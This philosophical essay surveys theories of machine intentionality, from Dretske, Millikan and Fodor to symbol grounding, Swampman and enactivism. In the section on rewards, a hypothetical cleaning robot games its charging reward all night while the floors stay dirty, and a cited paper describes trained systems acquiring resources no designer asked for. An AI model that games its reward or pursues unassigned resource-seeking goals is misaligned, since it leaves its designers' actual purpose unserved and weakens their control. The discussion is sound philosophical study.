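Dretske wanted a recipe for building a thinker out of parts we already understand. In a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he says that a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. A recipe for thought therefore can't include anyone's interpretations, because interpretations are thoughts. According to the same notes, he accepts Searle's conclusion about the Chinese Room and asks what we must add to a program.

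His first ingredient is original intentionality, which he thinks is neither rare nor special because even an ordinary compass has it. The needle indicates magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. But a compass can't be wrong independently of how we use it. If someone holds a magnet beside it, the needle still indicates the direction of the field around it, and we call it wrong because we were using it to find north. Similarly, Feser (2010) explains that a faulty doorbell that rings by itself still means that somebody has pressed the button, because we have given it the function of signaling that.

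Scaruffi, in *The Nature of Consciousness*, summarises the three types of representation that Dretske distinguishes:

- **Type I:** the elements have no power of their own to represent anything, as with a map or a code.
- **Type II:** the elements have a causal connection with what they indicate, as in a gauge, but people give them the job of indicating it.
- **Type III:** the elements have the job of indicating something without getting it from people.

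Biology is an obvious place to look for Type III. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. A magnet held overhead can draw them up into that water and kill them. We could equally say that their internal magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that the magnets correctly indicate the direction of the local field and the bacteria are just unlucky.

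So Dretske turned to learning. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. The butterfly's pattern produced a state in the jay's brain, and after the illness this state makes the jay avoid such butterflies. In Stephen Stich's summary of the general idea, conditioning makes an internal state cause a movement *because* of what the state indicates. The state now has the function of indicating that thing, and it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same pattern, the jay has misrepresented that butterfly as a monarch.

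Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning doesn't make such errors possible. If a harmless mimic can produce the state now, it could have done so while the jay was learning. In that case the state only ever indicated butterflies with a certain pattern, not monarchs. Dretske's best answer may be that monarchs, not mimics, made the jay sick, and that this explains why the state came to control what the jay eats. But that answer relies mainly on a history of success and failure, as Millikan's account does.

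On this account, most computers have no meanings of their own. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) holds that computers don't really handle numerical information, because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. He had already denied, in *Machines and the mental* (1985), that computers even add. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes his remark that if we credit a machine with adding, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached".

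Dretske returned to the question in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). According to a reply published with it, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), he assumed that a state's content can govern a system's behaviour only if the system acquired the state through the right interaction with its surroundings. This is the most persuasive version of the origin argument so far. If an engineer connects a light sensor to a robot's brakes because the sensor detects ice, her knowledge of what the sensor indicates explains the connection. But the argument applies to animals too, not just to designed machines. An inborn reflex is there before the animal has learned anything, so by this standard its content doesn't explain the animal's behaviour either.

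### Consciousness as the source

Fodor, Millikan and Dretske all leave out what it is like to have a thought. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, uses "phenomenal intentionality" for theories on which only something conscious, or at least potentially conscious, has genuine, underived intentionality.

Searle's version is his connection principle, that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. He argues this because we always think of things in one way rather than another. A man who has never heard of H₂O may want water without wanting H₂O. Searle holds that facts about neurons and behaviour don't settle which he wants, but his conscious experience does. On this view, a sleeping man can still believe that Paris is in France, since he could bring this to mind. A process in his nervous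 system that could never become conscious has only as-if intentionality.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that experience is in itself directed at the world. Seeing a red ball on a table is an experience *as of* a ball on a table, and a disembodied brain with the same experience would share this content. Uriah Kriegel treats experience as the source of all other aboutness. On his view, an unconscious state has content only insofar as an ideal interpreter would attribute it. This puts much of our mental life in the same category as words on a page.

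Error is easy to define on this account. If I seem to see a pool of water on the road ahead and the road is dry, my experience is wrong, whatever caused it and whatever it is for. Even someone who had always been wrong about such things could represent them. Defenders also appeal to self-knowledge. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, quoted in another survey, *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, says we can tell "from the inside" what we are thinking, which is hard to explain if the content depends on laws or ancestors we know nothing about.

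The main difficulty is that nobody knows how consciousness arises, so this account doesn't give Dretske his recipe. It also fits poorly with unconscious perception. If a brain process that could never become conscious guides a woman's hand around a cup, the process seems to represent where the cup is. Psychologists explain her movements by saying that it does, but Searle has to call this a manner of speaking.

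### Three machines

The accounts differ most clearly when we apply them to particular machines. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and turns on the boiler when the room falls below 18 degrees. A chess program with hand-written rules goes into a certain state when the opponent attacks its queen, and then moves the queen. A delivery robot learns by trial and error, with a reward for each parcel it delivers and a penalty for each fall. At first, a shiny floor puts it into a state, G, that has no effect on its wheels. After many falls on ice, G makes it brake. Later it also brakes on polished marble, which is dry and safe.

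The table shows whether each machine's state has a meaning of its own.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor: present laws | No, it can't be wrong about the room | Only through the people who enter the moves | Perhaps, but about shine, not ice |
| Millikan: selected function | Yes, though people did the selecting | Yes, though people did the selecting | Yes, about slippery ground |
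| Dretske: indicators recruited by learning | No, Type II | No, Type I | Yes, Type III, about ice |
| Phenomenal intentionality | No, unless it is conscious | No, unless it is conscious | No, unless it is conscious |

Suppose somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, and the boiler stays off in a freezing room. On Fodor's account, this isn't a mistake about the room. The lamp and the air both work by warming the strip, so neither one's link to the strip depends on the other's. On Dretske's account it is a mistake, but only because people use the strip to measure the room's temperature.

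On Millikan's account, a thermostat's function comes from its history. Manufacturers copy models that have kept rooms warm, so a new thermostat exists partly because earlier ones did this. It would still have the function of keeping the room warm in an abandoned house, where nobody cared about the temperature. If so, its state is about the room without depending on a present user. That state is not a belief, however, because Millikan holds that a belief must, among other things, be available for inference, and the thermostat's bent strip is not.

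The chess program's memory represents a queen by a code that its programmers chose, so Dretske would classify it as Type I. When a player enters a move wrongly, the program moves its queen away from an attack that isn't there. This may satisfy Fodor's conditions, since wrong entries have this effect only because right ones do. But the connection between the board and the memory depends on a person who intends to report the moves. Millikan can say the program's state is for protecting the queen, either because the programmers wrote it for that or because people kept copying a program that did it well.

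For Millikan, the meaning of the robot's G depends on its effect on the brakes. Braking in response to G prevented falls only when the ground was slippery, so G means slippery ground and the marble is a false alarm. Dretske reaches a similar conclusion if G came to control the brakes because it occurred with ice. But Fodor's account doesn't consider how the robot learned. Ice and marble now cause G in the same way, by shining, and if ice stopped shining, marble would still cause it. Fodor would have a better case for saying that G means ice if the robot could test the floor with one wheel and then cancel G.

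The robot's programmers decided that falling was bad, whereas nobody decided that sickness should be bad for the jay. Neither Millikan nor Dretske needs to treat this difference as important, because the robot and the jay each kept a response that had led to fewer bad results. A defender of the phenomenal account will say that the important difference is that sickness *feels* bad to the jay, and that the robot's training and whether anyone designed it are irrelevant.

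### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson says that the copy can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone, and that the sounds it makes have no meaning.

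On accounts such as Millikan's and Dretske's, none of Swampman's states is about anything, because his heart and brain are not copies of anything that natural selection kept and he hasn't learned anything. Many philosophers find this incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes their intuition by adapting Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*: if you tickle Swampman, does he not laugh? The case is no problem for Fodor, since Swampman has the same present dispositions as Davidson, or for the phenomenal account if Swampman is conscious.

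Historical theorists usually reply that we are not authorities on what thoughts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares thoughts with water. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and a liquid that only looked like water would not be water. If thoughts turn out to be states with a certain history, then Swampman has none, however convincing he seems. The comparison shows that our intuition that Swampman has thoughts could be wrong. But chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, and we have no comparable evidence that a state's history is what makes it a thought.

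As a second comparison, Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on its dashboard may move as the petrol runs down, but it doesn't have the function of showing how much is left, so it isn't malfunctioning if it sticks. That seems right, but an ordinary petrol gauge gets its function from the people who make and use it, so it doesn't follow that Swampman's hunger has no function either. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries a different reply, using cases in which a creature's internal workings don't match its surroundings. If a swamp creature appeared on a planet where nothing resembled a cow, it would be much less obvious that one of its brain states was about cows.

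Copying raises a more practical problem for machines. Suppose the manufacturer loads the trained robot's program into ten thousand new robots. On Millikan's account, each new G means slippery ground from the first day because it is a copy of a state that worked. On Dretske's stricter account, a new robot brakes on ice exactly as the old one does, but its G has no content that explains its braking, because the robot has learned nothing. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* suggests a way out, which is that a system can acquire a state at one time and the state can become representational at another. Engineers could then load a machine with states "destined" to represent particular things once it starts work. If this is possible, a machine can get a state from its designers and still come to have the state's meaning for itself.

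The chess program that appeared in a memory chip through a factory fault is another case like Swampman. On Millikan's account, its states have no function and therefore no content, while the states of the identical program from the shop have both. Here, as with Athena and the minutelings, having a designer helps a system's states to have content.

### Robby and the translation modules

Theories that ignore history have a different problem, which Anderson presents through a robot called Robby. He argues against what he calls functional intentionality, the view that a system believes something if one of its states represents it and plays the role of a belief in the system as a whole, and that the state's content depends on the information it carries. Anderson assumes that Robby meets this definition and is not conscious.

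1. John, who supports a family of 25, spends his fortune on Robby and sends him to a distant planet to mine C1, a compound used in medicine. Robby's sensors work only in that planet's strange conditions.
2. The market for C1 collapses. John moves Robby to a second planet, where by luck the C1-detectors respond to C2, a valuable solvent. Robby digs up C2 and calls it C1.
3. John fits a cheap translation module between Robby's language system and his voice, so that "C1" comes out as "C2". A second module changes "C2" back to "C1" in whatever Robby hears.

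Robby's central system still produces sentences about wanting C1 for medicine, but everyone hears that he wants C2 as a solvent. If the modules are part of Robby, he wants C2, but if they are separate devices attached to him, he wants C1 and the modules misreport what he wants. Anderson argues that a functional theory provides no principled way to decide whether the modules are part of Robby, and calls this the composition problem.

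He then tells the same story about a woman. Someone kidnaps his neighbour Sally and takes her to a planet where her senses fail in a way that makes her believe she is at home growing flowers. In fact she is mining C2, because her kidnapper has put two translation modules in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that the modules have repaired her and that she now wants to mine C2. If she found out after fifty years, she would rightly say that her kidnapper had wronged her.

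A functionalist might answer that words come to refer to whatever regularly causes people to use them, so after long enough on the second planet, Robby's "C1" would refer to C2. Anderson replies that only John's interests determine how long is long enough. The functionalist's answer also has the repugnant consequence that Sally's kidnapper would become innocent once her words changed their reference.

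Anderson thinks we know that the modules are not part of Sally because the deception matters to her. She is a moral patient, a being whose interests we ought to take into account. He concludes that we have to settle whether a machine is a moral patient before we can say whether it has beliefs. Unlike a thermostat, which could not believe anything, a dog could believe that there is food in its bowl.

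The composition problem is hardest for theories that consider only a system's inputs and outputs. A functionalist who also looks inside can point out that Robby plans his work in terms of C1, and would go on doing so if John removed the modules. If Robby had learned to recognise C1 by trial and error on the first planet, Dretske could also say that Robby's states are about C1, and that the modules are external to him because they played no part in the learning. We still couldn't say exactly when further training on the second planet would change what his states are about, but it wouldn't follow that the answer depends on our interests. There is also no exact day on which a child becomes an adult, and we don't conclude that whether someone is an adult depends on our interests.

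Robby might also complain if he discovered what John had done. Anderson will say that Sally's complaint differs because she has suffered. Her suffering explains why what her kidnapper did was terrible, but it less clearly explains why her thoughts were about flowers.

Anderson can't think of any source of intrinsic moral value other than consciousness, so in practice his theory will lead to the same conclusions as the phenomenal account. He allows for exceptions, because some unknown property might also have intrinsic value, and a conscious creature might have experiences that are neither good nor bad, so that nothing matters to it.

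Anderson adds that moral status may be decisive even if his theory of intentionality is false. Suppose Robby really wants C1, although he feels nothing. Installing the modules would frustrate Robby's desire, but if John doesn't install them, 25 people will lose their home. Anderson thinks we would treat Robby much more like a thermostat than like a human being, and that few people would care that his desire was genuine.

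## Can a machine learn meanings that its designer did not supply?

On Dretske's account, a robot that has learned to brake on ice has an internal state about ice, although nobody told it what ice looks like. But its engineers chose its sensors, wrote its learning procedure and decided that falls were bad. A defender of the origin argument can reply that the robot's meanings came from those choices.

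### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Suppose a woman has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad says that this would be difficult if Chinese were her second language and impossible if it were her first. Codebreakers manage something like the second-language task because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad adds that someone with no first language would do no better with the whole of Chinese literature, a claim that now matters for language models, which learn from text.

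Harnad thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the second position. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of its symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He takes the problem from Searle, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad's covers only systems of explicit symbols. Harnad thinks the problem can be solved, partly by using neural networks.

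In his proposal, a child who looks at horses forms what he calls iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that the horses cast on her retinas. She can compare these to judge how alike two horses look, but she can't use them to identify which animals are horses, because there are too many copies and they blend into those of mules and donkeys. For that she needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things she might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right name. This would connect the name "horse" to horses through the senses.

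Once a few names are connected in this way, others can inherit the connection. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then so is this definition:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Somebody who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes" if they could already recognise horses and stripes. Rapaport's program worked out that a brachet is a kind of hound, but it had no comparable ability to recognise a hound.

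Harnad holds that the meanings of a system's symbols are intrinsic to it if the symbols combine systematically and the system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things they refer to. On his account, a connection with horses is not enough for meaning. An iconic representation no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a name means nothing until it can combine with others into statements. He adds that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee "subjective meaning".

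### Nothing built in and nothing fed in

In Harnad's proposal, somebody has to tell the network when it has named a horse correctly. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argue that the network is then borrowing its categories from its teacher. They set a stricter standard, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition:

1. The machine may not start out with any meanings.
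2. Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside.
3. The machine may have its own sensors, procedures and other resources, provided that these do not already involve meaning.

Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to eight proposals from the fifteen years after Harnad's paper and conclude that all fail. Harnad's proposal fails even if the network learns without labelled examples, because it still needs built-in biases about which features to look for, and a person has to check whether its groupings make sense. Another proposal used Kismet, a robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A trainer showed Kismet a green object while saying "green", then hid the object until Kismet made a similar sound. They consider this not very different from loading a table of words into the robot.

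Taddeo and Floridi's objection to a system called CLARION matters most for the origin argument. CLARION tries out actions and learns from rewards and punishments which ones lead to its goal. Nobody tells it the correct action, but they object that "tasks, goals, success, failure, rewards and punishments are all established by the programmer". They make the same objection to programs produced by artificial evolution, since a programmer writes the formula that determines which programs survive. Ten years after their review, *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) still found no proposal that seemed to solve the problem of aboutness.

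Children would have trouble meeting this condition too. A child learns "green" much as Kismet does, from someone who already knows the word, and she may well be born with a readiness to learn it. Taddeo and Floridi reply that we can take an inborn readiness and a community of speakers for granted in humans, but not in machines. That is fair if the question is how meaning could arise where there was none. But the origin argument is about whether a machine's meanings are its own, and a child's word is her own even though her parents taught it to her. Taddeo and Floridi also say they are not arguing that engineers could never build a machine with grounded symbols. So a machine might fail their condition and still mean something by its symbols.

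The philosopher Vincent Müller doubts that anything could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, they propose that a machine's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that go with its actions, as in a simple device that follows a wall. They insist that the purpose of the action plays no part in producing the meaning. Müller replies in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015) that if the device has no goals, nothing it does is a success or a failure, and it is in the same position as a sunflower turning towards the sun. If it does have goals, it has received help that Taddeo and Floridi's own condition forbids.

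Müller also observes that the condition seems to exclude evolution, since a species that evolves a capacity for meaning passes it on to its young. This is a good reason not to use the condition to test whether a creature's meanings are its own.

Müller also criticizes the computer scientist Luc Steels's 2008 claim that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. Steels's robots develop a shared vocabulary by playing naming games with one another, without human intervention once the experiment has started. Müller questions whether their communication is a success for the robots themselves, because the programmers defined what counted as success.

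### Müller's paradox

Müller's *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009) presents a paradox for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer.

1. The symbols on which such a mind computes either have meaning already or do not.
2. If they do, the computing presupposes their meaning and cannot explain how the mind first acquired it.
3. If they do not, the mind has no beliefs, desires or intentions to begin with.
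4. But no system can acquire meaningful symbols without using states of that kind.
5. So if the mind is a computer, its meanings must be innate.

A machine that starts with meaningless symbols could therefore acquire meaning only by a process that involves no prior intentional states, and according to premise 4 there is no such process.

Müller supports premise 4 with the example of the word "gold". The metal, jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks all help to cause a person's use of the word. For it to refer to the metal rather than the shops, he argues, the speaker has to *want* to refer to the metal. Pointing doesn't settle what a word refers to, because somebody who points at a cat might be pointing at an animal, a colour or a flea. Müller thinks Searle was too generous to computers when he put himself in the Chinese room. Searle understands the English instructions, knows that Chinese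 is a language and may want to learn it, whereas a computer starts with no knowledge and no wants. Müller suggests that computers lack desire, and that desire is not computational.

Premise 4 can't be true of everything. The first animals with desires descended from organisms that had none, so at some point a process that involved no intentional states produced some. Müller could accept this and say that the process was not computation. He suggests that some of what the brain does is not computation, and that this, together with having a body, may explain how people acquire meanings. But he would then need a separate reason to think that computation can't do what evolution did, and the example of gold doesn't provide one.

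The example also concerns words in a public language. One of a frog's states can be about flies without the frog wanting to refer to them. If Dretske is right, a state is about one of its causes rather than the others because that cause helps explain how the state came to control behaviour. A computer's state can have that kind of history even if the computer began without any wants. Müller might say that such a state is not yet a symbol, but it would be enough to start with.

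### Bacon, ham and pork chops

In *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, Ressler (2003) looks for the points where a programmer's meanings enter a neural network. His example is a network that classifies pork products by smell. Sensors turn the smell into numbers, which pass through layers of connected units to three output units. The programmer decides that the first stands for bacon, the second for ham and the third for pork chops. She then gives the network labelled samples and adjusts the strength of its connections until its answers match the labels.

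Paul Churchland said that training gave a similar face-recognition network "rudimentary concepts". Ressler thinks this claim is too strong, because the programmer chooses the outputs and so also shapes everything that leads to them. Adding a fourth product might change every connection. The programmer also chooses the labels. If a network for classifying moral acts happened to end up with exactly the same connections as the one for pork products, nobody would infer that moral acts and pork products share a conceptual structure.

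He also considers a network that sorts smells into groups without labels. The programmer hasn't decided what the first unit stands for, so she has to find out by holding bacon in front of the sensors. But if she replaces the smell sensors with microphones, the same unit might respond to baritone voices, and nothing in the network registers the difference.

Ressler's remedy is to give the network a body, real or simulated, and let it start untrained. We could then interpret its behavior as we interpret other people's, instead of assigning meanings to its output units. The network might move aimlessly for a long time and break laboratory equipment. To learn anything, it would probably need something like pleasure and pain, and Ressler warns that building these in may bring back the programmer's intentionality.

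### A robot looks for its charger

Suppose an engineer builds a cleaning robot for offices. In each office the charger stands under one of several lamps, and each lamp flashes in its own pattern. The engineer doesn't know which pattern will mark the charger in any particular office. For each pattern the robot stores a number, V, which is its estimate of how reliably that pattern leads to the charger. Every V starts at 0. When the robot follows a pattern and current flows into its battery, it changes the V for that pattern by this rule:

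V ← V + 0.1(1 − V)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V, so each success moves V a tenth of the way towards 1. Starting from 0, V rises to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271 over three successes. If the robot follows a pattern and finds no charger, V loses a tenth of its value. When its battery is low, the robot usually follows the pattern with the highest V, though it occasionally tries another.

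In one office the charger is under a lamp that gives a double flash, and the robot learns to follow double flashes. The engineer supplied:

- sensors that can tell the patterns apart,
- a reward, which the robot receives when current flows into its battery, and
- the rule for changing V.

She did not supply:

- the fact that a double flash marks the charger here, or
- the values that V finally reaches for the various patterns.

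The same program in another office might learn to follow a slow pulse. The engineer could learn where either charger was by reading the robot's memory, so the robot did not get this information from her. She can reward the robot for charging without knowing which lamp it should follow, whereas the trainer of Ressler's network had to know which samples were bacon before she could label them.

The robot can also be wrong. If the caretaker moves the charger, the robot keeps following the double flash for a while, with its estimate falling from 0.271 to about 0.244 after the first failure. Relabelling the lamps in the manual or deciding that V measures something else would not change this. But if somebody replaced the light sensor with a microphone, the robot would probably run out of power. So the robot is a small example of what Ressler recommends, in that its behaviour connects its internal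 states with its surroundings.

### Does the reward fix the purpose?

Someone who accepts all this can still say that the robot has learned only a means. If the engineer had connected the reward to the bumper instead of the battery, the same rule would have taught the robot to follow whichever lamp led it into a wall, and hitting the wall would have counted as success. On this view, the robot learned by itself where the charger was, but it looks for the charger only because the engineer chose to reward charging. Samuel would call following the double flash a subsidiary intention, and Taddeo and Floridi would say that the robot succeeds by the programmer's standard.

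But animals don't choose their rewards either. A rat can learn which lever delivers sugar, but it finds sugar rewarding because its ancestors ate better if they liked sweet things. If evolution had attached the reward to something else, the rat would have learned to look for that instead. Yet we don't deny that the rat's interest in sugar is its own. On this view, choosing a reward determines the conditions under which a creature acquires a purpose, but not whose purpose it is.

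A defender of the first view will point out that the engineer wanted something from the robot, while evolution has no wants, so only the robot's purpose can belong to somebody else. But the lighthouse keeper's liking for solitude was her own, even though the laboratory that built her wanted something from her too. A retriever's keenness to fetch is also its own, though breeders selected for it.

The reward can also fail to match the engineer's purpose. She wanted clean offices, and rewarded charging only because a robot with a flat battery can't clean. If she was careless about when the robot should look for its charger, it may leave the charger and return to it all night, collecting a reward each time, while the floors stay dirty. Its behaviour then serves no purpose of hers, because the robot did not acquire her purpose from the reward she chose.

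This doesn't show that the robot has a purpose of its own. A reward in this robot is just an event that triggers a calculation. Even if that calculation makes V a record of where the charger is, it doesn't follow that the robot wants to be charged. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Unlike a network trained on labelled examples, which learns to give a better answer to each input separately, a reinforcement learner can learn to act now to improve its situation later. Butlin thinks that if it also uses a model of its surroundings to compare possible futures, we may reasonably say that it acts for reasons. The cleaning robot has no such model, so it could be at most a minimal agent. Since people choose the rewards in nearly all such systems, Butlin's view implies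 that a system can be an agent even if someone else chose its rewards.

A more ambitious proposal is to let the machine work out what its goals are. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) describe a program that starts with no knowledge of its goals or abilities. By observing its actions and their results, it learns which final state its behaviour seems to aim at, what each action requires, and how each action helped to reach that state. They say that events then have a "first-person" meaning for the program, because it recognises how those events help or hinder its goals. They call this meaning "cold" because it involves no feeling.

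Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that a program can see itself as having a goal without having one, and that the goals it attributes to itself may play no part in producing its behaviour. Similarly, a man may believe that he runs every morning for his health when he does it to get out of the house. Müller would also ask how the program can interpret itself, since an interpretation is already about something. The program discovers for itself which goal fits its behaviour, but its programmers built it to look for one.

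## Do living things have purposes that machines cannot have?

The program that Botelho and colleagues describe can identify which goal its behaviour serves, but it continues to exist whether or not it reaches that goal, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why a bacterium can have purposes of its own and a machine can't, whatever program it runs and however much it has learned.

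### The oak and the bed

The contrast between living things and artefacts goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Physics*, he says that animals, plants and elements such as earth and fire each have within themselves "a principle of motion and of stationariness". An acorn, for example, grows into an oak without anyone shaping it. A bed can rot or burn because it is wood, but considered as a bed it has "no innate impulse to change".

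*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies this contrast to AI systems. An oak takes in nourishment, grows and reproduces because of the kind of thing it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because of the people who make and use it. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but nothing in silicon or in an algorithm is directed towards maximising a reward or serving a customer. In Fourie's view, people impose those ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment.

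Fourie also explains how a machine can do things nobody asked for. Aristotle observed that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, a relation called hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if engineers train a system to plan far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to do its task, although no designer told it to. Fourie concludes that people have to manage such goals and can't remove them as they would remove bugs. As with Samuel's subsidiary intentions, the ultimate goal still comes from the makers.

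However, hypothetical necessity doesn't show that a machine's end still belongs to its designers. The same necessity holds for ends that nobody imposed. For example, an oak must have roots to take up water. Fourie's claim that a machine's ends are not its own depends on classifying the machine as an artefact. But an imposed end can become part of a thing's nature. Breeders gave retrievers their keenness to fetch, for example, and it is now part of the dogs' nature. To show that this can't happen in a machine, we need to know what having such a nature involves.

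Immanuel Kant suggested an answer in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't replace a missing wheel or make more watches. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The parts of an organism produce one another, so the organism is in a sense both cause and effect of itself. Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes in order to study them, but he denied that we could know they really do.

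### Something to lose

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and it meets two conditions:

1. The components continually regenerate the network that produces them.
2. They make the system a distinct unit.

A living cell is the standard example of something that produces itself. Chemical reactions inside it produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory produces cars but does not produce itself.

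Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) use this idea in *Autonomy* to distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it can interact stably or flexibly with its surroundings, even if a designer decided what the system is and what counts as success for it. Researchers have called robots autonomous because they carry their own power supply, and some have even applied the word to remotely controlled Mars explorers. Constitutive autonomy belongs only to systems that create and maintain themselves as distinct things, and most artificial agents lack it. Researchers who model an agent often just stipulate which conditions would destroy it and then study how it avoids them.

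The cleaning robot that learns to find its charger has some behavioural autonomy. But if its battery runs flat, it stands in the corridor until somebody charges it, and then it carries on as before. A mouse that runs out of food can't wait like this. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made much of this difference in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing constantly replaces the matter it consists of, so it can't simply persist as a stone does. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going in order to exist, and it may fail. Jonas thought that need and concern begin here. (The contrast isn't perfectly sharp. A tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, can dry out, stop nearly all its metabolism for years, and revive when it gets wet.)

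Philosophers who base a theory of mind on such ideas call themselves enactivists. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. So some things in its surroundings help it to go on existing, and others threaten it.
3. Those things are good or bad for the organism itself, whether or not anyone is watching.
4. So when it seeks the first and avoids the second, it acts for its own sake, and these things matter to it.

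Sugar is food to a bacterium swimming towards it, whether or not anyone interprets the bacterium that way. Unlike the accounts of Millikan and Dretske, this one doesn't depend on the past either, so Swampman, if he is alive, will need food from his first day.

The weakest step is from 3 to 4. A candle flame helps keep itself alight by melting wax and drawing it up the wick. A draught is bad for the flame in that it may put the flame out, but nobody thinks draughts matter to flames. Enactivists can reply that a flame makes neither its wick nor a boundary around itself. That is a good reason to deny that a flame is autopoietic, but it doesn't explain why making a boundary would cause anything to matter.

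Another difficulty is that autopoiesis may not come in degrees. Froese and colleagues quote Varela's view that a system is either autopoietic or not. If so, a hungry bacterium is exactly as autopoietic as a well-fed one, and autopoiesis doesn't explain why hunger is bad for the bacterium before it dies. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore adds the condition of adaptivity, which requires an organism to register whether it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive and to respond accordingly. This is plausible, but a robot with a battery gauge does something similar. If neither self-production nor self-monitoring is enough by itself, enactivists still have to explain why the two together would make things matter to a system.

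### Stones, flies and androids

In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Douglas Long argues that only living things have psychological states, because only their behaviour can express such states. He discusses Wittgenstein's request that we look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. This seems senseless, but when we look at a wriggling fly, the idea of pain can "get a foothold". Long points out that the wriggling alone doesn't explain the difference. A toy beetle with a watch battery might crawl across a table just as realistically, but we would stop thinking it was trying to get anywhere once we knew what it was. We think the fly is trying to escape because we know something about how flies live and what they need.

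Long finds support in Jay Rosenberg, a philosopher who believed a machine could in principle be a person. Rosenberg discussed ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist by picking out key words in what users typed. He thought ELIZA's basic problem was that it couldn't care about its users, rather than that it couldn't understand them. Rosenberg hoped that later machines might care about things, but Long doubts it. Engineers could make a robot scream and run from a dangerous dog, but Long sees no point in a display of fear by something that can't suffer or die. He doubts the robot would care whether a dog tore it apart or a technician dismantled it for cleaning.

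The philosopher William Lycan challenges Long with an android called Harry, whose behaviour nobody could tell from a human being's. Lycan grants that Harry's purposes came from his designers, but asks why their origin should matter. Long repeats the origin argument, replying that the designers ultimately contrived those purposes and that such a machine is "a useful extension of the human power to achieve ends".

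But Long can't rely on the fact that engineers planned Harry's character, because of what he says about Hubert, another of Lycan's examples. Hubert is a human being whom scientists assemble from synthetic cells. Long agrees that Hubert would have a mind, provided that the cells form a growing, functioning organism, and he says that what counts against robots is "not their artificiality". The scientists might have planned Hubert's character as carefully as the engineers planned Harry's. If that wouldn't prevent Hubert from having a mind, it can't be what prevents Harry from having one. Long's case against Harry therefore has to depend entirely on Harry's not being alive.

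Lycan's third character, Henrietta, makes it harder to believe that being alive is so important. Surgeons replace her neurons one by one with tiny devices that do the same job, as in the story of Otto, and then replace the rest of her body. Long once thought that she would stop having psychological states when her own brain was dead. He now allows that with an electronic brain in an otherwise living body, she might still count as a living thing, with needs carried over from her earlier life. But he thinks that once no living tissue remains, her talk of food and friends no longer expresses anything.

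The last living part to be replaced might be her liver. It is hard to believe that replacing it would end her love for her friends if she still thought, planned and remembered in the same way. Long could say that her living organs gave her real needs. But an artificial liver might also need regular supplies, and without them the rest of her might break down beyond repair. He would have to explain why only a living organ's needs count.

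### Metabolism and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a narrower claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Like Searle, he calls his position biological naturalism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

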